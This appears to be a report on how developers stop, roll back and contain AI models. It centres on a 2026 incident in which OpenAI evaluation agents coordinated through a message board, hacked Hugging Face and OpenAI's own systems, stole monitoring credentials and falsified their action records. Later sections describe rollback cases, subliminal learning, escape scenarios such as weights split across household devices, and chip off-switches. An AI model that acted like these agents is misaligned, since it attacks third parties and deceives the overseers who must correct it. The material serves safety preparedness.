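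*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares the incident with research on industrial accidents. That research describes an incubation period, when warnings accumulate and nobody recognises them. Lemieux and Abouzeid find a close match, but they call their work a test of plausibility and note that their evidence is limited to what companies disclosed. The idea fits the weeks before July 8 well. One team had seen the message board, another had investigated the network scanning, and the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not have all the information.

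The research model also kept learning during the delay. OpenAI reports that it trained this model during the weeks when agents had the message board and the unintended internet access. In rare cases, training rewarded agents for cooperating through improvised channels. A public model normally stays the same while its developer decides how to respond, but a model in training keeps changing, and the behaviour in question may become stronger.

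### An attack without a known source

Between Saturday, July 11 and Monday, July 13, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data, in an attempt to score better on ExploitGym.

By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had detected the intrusion, closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It could tell that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents ran on. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

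OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know they were attacking anyone, while Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. The investigators could not tell why so many ended then.

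On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems started a new investigation. Responders first connected it with Hugging Face on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

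In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) stresses that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. These accounts are compatible because the alert came from inside OpenAI, but OpenAI needed evidence from both companies to identify the attack. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link the activity to the attack.

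However, OpenAI could start stopping agents without linking them to the Hugging Face attack. At 17:37 on July 19, responders began ending the active ExploitGym runs because of what the agents were doing to OpenAI itself. They already had evidence of an administrator-level compromise on July 5. Most of the avoidable delay therefore came from the decisions to let the run continue on June 27 and to restart the tests on July 7. Not knowing who had attacked Hugging Face probably mattered more for the next step, shutting down a whole family of models rather than one test.

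Even on July 19, the first stop came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began ending the runs, an agent solved the hacking task OpenAI had actually assigned it.

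### Ten days to stop one family of models

Ending the ExploitGym runs left the same models available for other work. OpenAI shut them down in stages over the next ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Active ExploitGym runs | New ExploitGym runs and other work with the same models |
| July 20 | All new ExploitGym runs | Other work with the same models |
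| July 23 | All work with the model family, according to internal reports | At least one little-used checkpoint |
| July 25 | All training and use of the main research model and its derivatives | The little-used checkpoint |
| July 29 | The little-used checkpoint | Nothing that OpenAI has disclosed |

OpenAI does not say what it still had to stop on July 25, two days after staff reported that the whole family was shut down. The staff report may have covered only the jobs that people knew about. On July 28 OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. A day later it shut down another checkpoint of the same family. The July 28 statement may have been accurate for the exact model it described, but most readers would have concluded that no closely related model was still running. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in June, when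 it announced a withdrawal 69 minutes before one user lost access.

Finding the last copy of a model is difficult because the developer's list of copies has to be almost perfect. Suppose a model has 100 checkpoints and derivatives, and each has a 99% chance of being on the list. If omissions are independent, the chance that the list is complete is 0.99^100, or about 37%. These numbers are invented, and real omissions would not be random. People quickly remember a checkpoint that half the company uses, but forget one that somebody started weeks ago and rarely looks at. The one OpenAI found last had little traffic.

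A useful inventory would record which checkpoint each model came from, where its copies are, who runs them and what credentials the copies hold. It would also list the models trained on each model's outputs, since developers often use one model to produce training data for another. METR did not investigate whether the research model would eventually have contributed to public models in this way. OpenAI has not said how many derivatives it stopped on July 25, or what it counted as a derivative.

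A model's access can also remain after the model is shut down. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised part of the research network. OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage instead of destroying them, deleted the copies in their original research locations, and began changing the encryption keys.

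OpenAI also took a much blunter step immediately after the incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and staff reviewed each job before letting it resume. A developer ordering such a pause needs to know what each job can do, but not which checkpoint it uses, so the pause can stop forgotten copies. It can still miss a copy running without these capabilities, and it interrupts a lot of harmless work. The pause also disrupted safety research, which OpenAI prioritized when moving work to more secure systems.

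### Tools for halting work across a company

By late August, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by job type, agent type or evaluation task. With such a tool, a responder could stop every ExploitGym run with one instruction, but only if every job were labeled accurately. The description covers only evaluations, and OpenAI also had to stop training and other uses of the model. To find the last checkpoint, the tool would have to search by a model's ancestry.

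A company-wide switch also has to be out of the agents' reach. On July 19, the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and credentials for its monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises developers to assume that models may attack the control systems, and to use several independent controls.

The company has also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but not during these tests. OpenAI says the system it has since deployed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate comes from replaying the incident with monitors the company had improved with hindsight, so a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

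Staff received an alert on June 27 but let the run continue. OpenAI is therefore also setting clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is working on ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, and eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. If such a system had existed on July 19, it could have saved some of the five and a half hours. It would also end some legitimate experiments.

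*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the power to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. OpenAI has now used that power once, though slowly. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it added checkpoint encryption, monitoring of all activity, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A developer could test its own arrangements with a drill in which it orders staff to stop an old model family and measures how long they take to find the last copy.

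Responders also need to choose in advance which AI they will use to investigate. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The METR investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception by Sol but were not confident that they would have detected it. A developer that shuts down a suspect model family may lose its best tool for working out what happened, or may have to trust a closely related model.

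### How much of a warning it was

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. It calls the incident the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. The agents kept trying to solve them, and messages from other agents drew them further from their assignments. The agents also ran without the safeguards around OpenAI's public products. In later tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

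*Fixed or just hidden?* objects that none of these ingredients is unusual, since developers build agents to persist. A later OpenAI experiment, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), supports the objection. Researchers simulated the test environment using ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed tempting targets around it. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials. Astra never did, which suggests that better training can help, although Astra might also have left the targets alone because it recognised them as bait.

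For the METR investigation, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but they found more organisation and deceit than the word "cheating" suggests. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, although OpenAI also found some that refused. Many researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but human investigators have to rely on the same kind of records.

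Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story of Alex, was one of the METR investigators. Speaking for herself, she calls the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. It felt to her more than halfway from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In late August she forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised deployment running inside a developer.

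OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", so the disagreement is mainly about how far the unusual setting explains it. For shutdown, Cotra's forecast is the more worrying part. OpenAI took until July 29 to find a checkpoint, even though, as far as anyone knows, no agent was hiding it. The agents in July made little effort to deceive people, and there is no evidence that they tried to keep themselves running. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations similarly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

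What OpenAI should have done about GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how much of the behaviour the test setting explains. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, but OpenAI kept it available to customers and maintains that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. Keeping it available is reasonable if the test conditions caused the behaviour. If Sol has the same tendency in other work, customers depend on those safeguards working, and the case for replacing it with an earlier model is stronger.

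## Going back to an earlier version

A *rollback* replaces a suspect model with an earlier one, or undoes a change to the software around a model, such as its instructions or filters. The *fallback model* is whatever takes over the withdrawn model's work, even if that is an ordinary program or a team of people. Developers roll changes back quite often, usually for more routine reasons than a defection, and a few of these rollbacks are well documented.

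### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

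A day was fairly quick for a service with 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Conditions were also close to ideal, because the previous version had been in service only days earlier and OpenAI still had everything it needed to run it. A day would be far too slow against a hostile model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did serious damage within hours. A developer facing agents like these would have to stop them before restoring service, and customers would have no service in the meantime unless a fallback was already running.

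OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the results of automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and the launch process included no test for it.

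OpenAI went ahead with the launch because users in the trial reacted well, a decision it now calls wrong. The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. The company has since committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

### What each kind of rollback repairs

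An agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists six parts of an agent: the model, its prompts, its stored memory, its tools, the software that coordinates its work, and the rules that constrain it. A developer can roll back most of these separately, but rolling one back helps only if the fault is in that part.

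Restoring an earlier system prompt repairs faults that the newer prompt caused. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming agent, to write no more than 25 words between actions and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the instruction as the last of three faults behind complaints that Anthropic had been investigating since early March. On April 7, Anthropic had reversed a change that lowered the model's default reasoning effort, and on April 10 it had fixed a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning. The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but uneven decline. At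 first, Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

The fault can also be in ordinary code. Ticong (2025) reported that xAI's chatbot Grok produced hate speech and extremist posts over 16 hours in July 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update in code that fed into the bot, and removed the code.

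If the fault is in the weights, restoring an older prompt will not fix it, and a new prompt only hides it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's habit of putting goblins into its metaphors. OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool, but also published a command that removes the instruction. Anyone who controlled the prompt could likewise remove an instruction meant to restrain a hostile model, and so could an agent with permission to edit its own configuration.

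Rolling back a safety classifier is mainly a fix for excessive blocking. If Anthropic restored Fable 5's original classifier, for example, it would block fewer harmless requests but reopen the bypass that led to the recall. In an emergency, a developer will usually want stricter filters, whether old or new. But filters and monitors are tuned to particular models. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that an upgrade can leave a company overnight with monitoring calibrated to the previous model. Rolling back a model can likewise leave the company with monitoring calibrated to the newer one.

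Returning a model's tools and permissions to an earlier, narrower set limits what it can reach, whatever its aims. This is quick and is a sensible first step while staff work out what is wrong. But a model may still hold a credential from before the change, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, so staff must also cancel credentials. If the model acquired a bad aim in training, narrower permissions can at best contain the model, and the developer needs to restore weights from before the aim arose.

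### What a developer has to keep ready

A developer can restore old weights only if it has kept them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were research, users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. It did not list emergency rollback as a reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, noted that the promise would lapse if Anthropic failed, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

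*Proof of retention*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs only a few hundred dollars a year. The post points out that a developer could delete an old model without any outsider knowing. It proposes that developers register a digital fingerprint of each file when they archive it, then regularly publish a mathematical proof that they still hold the matching file. An auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. The post aims to help AI systems trust developers' promises to keep old models, but fingerprints would also be useful in a rollback. Agents with administrator access, like OpenAI's in July, might alter the checkpoints meant to replace them, and a fingerprint kept elsewhere would expose the change.

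Serving an old model costs much more than storing it. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old ones. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed every model from before October 2025 as retired. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 partly available because it was popular, but The Decoder, in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, found no commitment to do the same for later models. To go back two years, Anthropic would have to bring most models out of storage and run them on serving software that has changed since.

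Customers' software also has to work with both versions. Anthropic's newest programming interface rejects "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Programs written for older models may still send it. Going back can cause similar trouble if a program relies on something the older model lacks. Even neighbouring versions may need different settings. In April, Claude Code was using a higher default reasoning effort for Opus 4.7 than for Anthropic's other models.

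Customers also need tests showing that their own tasks still run on the fallback. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and tells customers to try the replacement well before the retirement date. In an emergency, customers would get no notice, so they have to test the fallback routinely.

One way to make going back routine is to give the fallback model some of the real work all the time. Fable 5 has a similar arrangement. Requests that its classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, the model that took over during the recall. Opus 4.8 is therefore already running and regularly serving Fable's users, and Anthropic does not plan to retire it before May 28, 2027. But the blocked requests are ones that looked like hacking, so they provide little evidence about whether Opus 4.8 could take over a long engineering project.

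Carlucci and colleagues turn this kind of preparation into a formal requirement. In June 2026 they applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to an imaginary AI developer, which they put together from real companies' public documents. One of the eight hazards they identify is a deployment that "creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown". From it they derive three rules:

- The developer must not create such dependencies, technical or operational, at any point while the system runs.
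- If one arises anyway, the developer must restore its ability to roll back or shut down before the AI does any more safety-relevant work.
- If the dependency has already led to losses, the developer must cut the AI off by other means, such as isolating the network, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

A company would break the first rule if only its newest model could operate the software that installs models, or if its staff no longer understood that software well enough to use it. The analysis uses an imaginary developer, so it doesn't show that any real company is in this position. Companies' published documents mention falling back to a weaker, trusted model or to human-led work, but Carlucci and colleagues could not find who is responsible for making that switch.

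### How much work a fallback can do

Suppose that 1,000 computers running the current model finish a million tasks a day. The developer withdraws that model and loads a year-old one onto the same computers. The older model needs 1.5 times as much computing per task, perhaps because it makes more false starts, so it can attempt only about 667,000 tasks a day. It fails 20% of those and finishes about 533,000, or 53% of the normal amount. In general:

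share of normal work = (1 − share of tasks failed) ÷ computing per task relative to the current model

These invented figures show how the result might change with the age of the fallback.

| Fallback | Relative computing per task | Share of tasks failed | Share of normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 1.2 | 5% | 79% |
| One year older | 1.5 | 20% | 53% |
| Two years older | 2 | 50% | 25% |

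More computers solve only part of the problem. With 1,500 of them, the year-old model could attempt all one million tasks but would still finish only 800,000. If the other 200,000 are too hard for it, they must wait or people must do them. The formula also assumes that failures are obvious. If the older model produces bad work that looks finished, finding it takes more time. After a break-in like the one in July, some of the computers may be unavailable while staff rebuild them.

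Deciding beforehand which tasks come first makes a large difference. If 300,000 of the million tasks are urgent, the year-old model can attempt all of them every day using less than half of its computing. Whether it succeeds depends on the task, so customers should test it on the urgent ones first.

### Choosing a safe version

OpenAI knew which version of GPT-4o to restore because the fault had appeared with a single update. After a defection, a developer may not know when the model developed the aim behind it. The last version before anyone noticed trouble may already have that aim.

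ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" illustrates how far back a fault can go. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it found that ChatGPT was using the word almost three times as often as before GPT-5.1 came out. It thinks the habit may have started earlier. Months later it found the main cause. While training models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

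The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI thinks one reason is that it reused model outputs from one stage of training as examples in another. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have reduced the goblins but not eliminated them. To eliminate them, OpenAI would have had to go back about half a year, to a version before GPT-5.1.

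OpenAI could search its training data for the word "goblin", but other traits may leave nothing to search for. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, sometimes came to favour cats as well. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a similar result with paraphrases of ordinary text. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for the first model's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

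Researchers still dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. A love of cats is also very different from a plan to resist shutdown. But inspecting a model's training data is not enough to rule out that it has inherited something from a suspect model.

A developer should therefore choose a fallback by which models contributed to its training, because release dates can mislead. A public model released in spring may have learned from the outputs of an internal model that was not released until summer. If the internal model defects, the spring model may be compromised too, despite its earlier release. The developer should rule out any version that trained on the suspect model's outputs, and be wary of one that the suspect model helped to train or grade. Without good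 records, the developer can only go further back, without being sure that the older version is unaffected.

By this standard, Opus 4.8 would have been a doubtful fallback if Fable 5 had defected. It was only about two weeks older, judging by Anthropic's retirement schedule, and it could also find the software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Sending users to Opus 4.8 complied with an order that named two other models, but did not address the behaviour that had alarmed officials.

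Testing the candidate version helps, but it can miss bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which it gave almost no bad answers in standard tests. When they put a system prompt about coding before the same questions, it gave bad answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. An old model's original test results may also be unreliable if the suspect model helped write or score the tests. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that the developer discard those results and test again with independent tools.

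Going further back lowers the risk of a shared flaw but means using a less capable model. In the table above, a fallback two years old does less than half as much work as one a year old. An older model that shares the flaw is probably less able to act on it, which is a reason to go further back when in doubt. The developer could also use different versions for different work, keeping the oldest model for work close to the weights and the security systems, where a mistake would be worst, and a newer one for tasks such as summarising meetings.

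### What a rollback leaves in place

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the text it is working from) and its effects on the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the effects.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of that state, whoever is restoring it can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The paper sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how easily people can undo the results. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 fell into the worst, which includes sending information to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample of these draft ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 stayed the same, and nearly all the others changed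 to harder to undo.

Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file recovered the original text but erased what someone else had written in the meantime. A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already taken. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent makes a bank transfer, and its software then restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a second payment. The paper surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an action happens exactly once.

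Researchers are building better tools for undoing an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of everything done so far. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's external effects until the whole task has passed a check, which is safer than undoing them but means waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recent methods and finds that they all still depend on how outside services treat an action once it has gone through. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory between tasks and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism.

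These tools mostly address honest mistakes. An undo list is only as reliable as the record it is built from, and a hostile agent might falsify that record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The record would have to be kept where the agent cannot write to it.

After a defection, the most urgent things to clean up would be credentials, accounts and running programs. Carlucci and colleagues list them among the things a developer must remove after an AI has exceeded its permissions. If staff miss them, the fallback model may find and use them, as a second model did with leftover material at OpenAI in July.

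Developers may also need to roll back other models that trained on the suspect model's outputs or took over parts of its weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that developers should measure how complete a rollback is across all the descendants they have discovered, such as add-ons, cached results and downstream agents. The measurement leaves out undiscovered descendants, so a rollback can look complete when it isn't.

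Code is probably the largest job. A model that has written software for a year will have code throughout a company's systems, including in the tests that check new code. The fallback model will read that code and build on it. Carlucci and colleagues want the developer to trace every affected piece and everything that depends on it, but they warn that a correction can introduce new faults. Deleting a year of code at once would break most of what people had built on it. A developer would more likely start by rechecking the code that controls access, monitoring and training, and run the fallback for months alongside software that nobody had yet rechecked.

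## Copies the developer cannot switch off

A developer can withdraw, shut down or roll back a model only on computers it controls or can get others to control. Copies end up beyond that control if the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or the model copies itself to machines elsewhere. Somebody else then has to stop those copies, and who that is depends on how they got out.

### Who could still act

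A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the ability to switch the model off, so the decision to publish is the last reliable chance to hold it back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the file down and cloud companies can stop offering the model, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The developer can only warn them and ask them to stop using the model. Most users don't want to run a hostile model and would probably stop if they believed the warning. Some would never hear it, and others would be using a fine-tuned version under a different name without realising that the warning applied to them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that people can also modify open models with little oversight, so early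 signs of trouble are easier to miss.

A thief wants to keep running the model and will ignore any warning, but still needs powerful chips. If the thief rents them, the cloud company can close the account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware and rates cutting off cloud access as ready to use, because cloud companies already do this to customers who break their rules. But the thief can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and no cloud company can shut down machines the thief owns. Only a state could seize those machines or cut their power. If the thief is a state, other governments have few good options.

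The cloud company also has to notice the stolen model. Researchers have used data much like its billing records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was hiding it. But a thief only needs to run the finished model, which takes far less computing than training. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made companies report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. If one copy of a human-level system needs 10^14 operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed, a cluster just under that limit could run almost a million copies.

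A copy that a model has started on its own might be on a rented server, a hacked one or many of both. The owner of a hacked machine can wipe it, a cloud company can close a rented account, and a network operator can cut the connection. Speed matters most in this case. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has got out but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. A call to one cloud company might be enough during this window, but later the copies may be on machines belonging to thousands of people in many countries. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

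Some AI models have resisted being shut down in experiments, so responders should expect an escaped copy to try to survive. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the emergency seems to be ending, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. The model would run very slowly but be easy to store. A two-terabyte model would take up only one gigabyte on each of 2,000 devices, and few owners would notice.

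Responders may know which building a copy is in but not which machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers cutting all power, including backup power, to an entire data centre or only to particular servers. Cutting power to the whole building also stops any unrelated computing there, perhaps for a bank or a hospital. The paper therefore stresses keeping AI chips apart from other important computing. Operators would have to arrange this separation well before an emergency.

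Companies already sell products called AI kill switches, but these solve an easier problem than stopping a copy outside the developer's control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce. It can halt a single request, one agent or everything in a company's account, and it blocks the credentials agents need. This is useful against an agent working inside a customer's own systems. A copy with its own weights on a stranger's server can keep running without those credentials.

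### Chips that need permission to run

Chip makers could gain some control over distant copies by building chips that stop working unless they regularly receive new permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a security module in every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless it found a valid *operating licence*, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

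Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why the chip should need permission to continue instead of waiting for an order to stop. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. In his design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and disables the part of the chip it controls.
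2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants permission.
3. That authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for this number only, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block disables its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

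Each block controls something simple but essential, such as addition or the routing of data, so the chip produces faulty results if its blocks stop working. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this for each additional chip.

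Other designs are less strict when a licence lapses. Ansari describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. That would make a large training run impractical, but it offers less protection against an escaped model, because 10,000 unlicensed chips would still do the work of 100 normal ones.

Even in Petrie's design, refusing a new licence doesn't stop a chip at once. He suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't shut down chips in legitimate use. Each licence also allows a set number of operations rather than hours, so a chip with enough left for three days at full speed could run for a month at a tenth of that speed, provided nobody switched it off.

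A more basic problem is that the licence applies to a chip, and a chip can run any model. To stop one escaped copy, the authoriser has to know which chips it is using. If the copy has broken into a hospital's servers, refusing those chips a licence also stops the hospital's own work. If nobody knows where the copy is, the authoriser can only stop it by refusing licences to everyone. Licensing is better suited to smuggled chips, or to a thief whose data centre is known. The main near-term use CNAS proposes is enforcing export controls, and it wants a system for tracking who owns each chip.

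Licensing would also give attackers a new target, the signing keys. They could steal the keys to issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy to disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, storing backups in different places and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. These precautions would be very important against a hostile AI skilled at hacking, since breaking into the authoriser's computers may be easier than altering thousands of circuits. Politics is another obstacle. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that a foreign power can disable. Sharing the decision among several countries might help, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

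### What exists today

Many of the components already exist. CNAS points out that iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorised apps, and that Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres for tampering. Intel has sold licences that unlock extra features on its processors. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier proposal by Petrie, suggests using firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Existing chips with common security features, which the H100 appears to have, could support this version within a year, but attackers with physical access and expensive equipment might get round it.

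Ansari says purpose-built off-switches are technically plausible but have no working prototype yet. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate of four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If companies started in December 2026, enough chips would be in use by mid-2032 on the faster estimate and by the end of 2034 on the slower one. People could still use older chips that have no switch.

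Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects the idea, saying in its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The US Congress isn't proposing to require kill switches either. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where exported AI chips are, to prevent smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, notes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out interpreting it as requiring a kill switch.

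The location checks could measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

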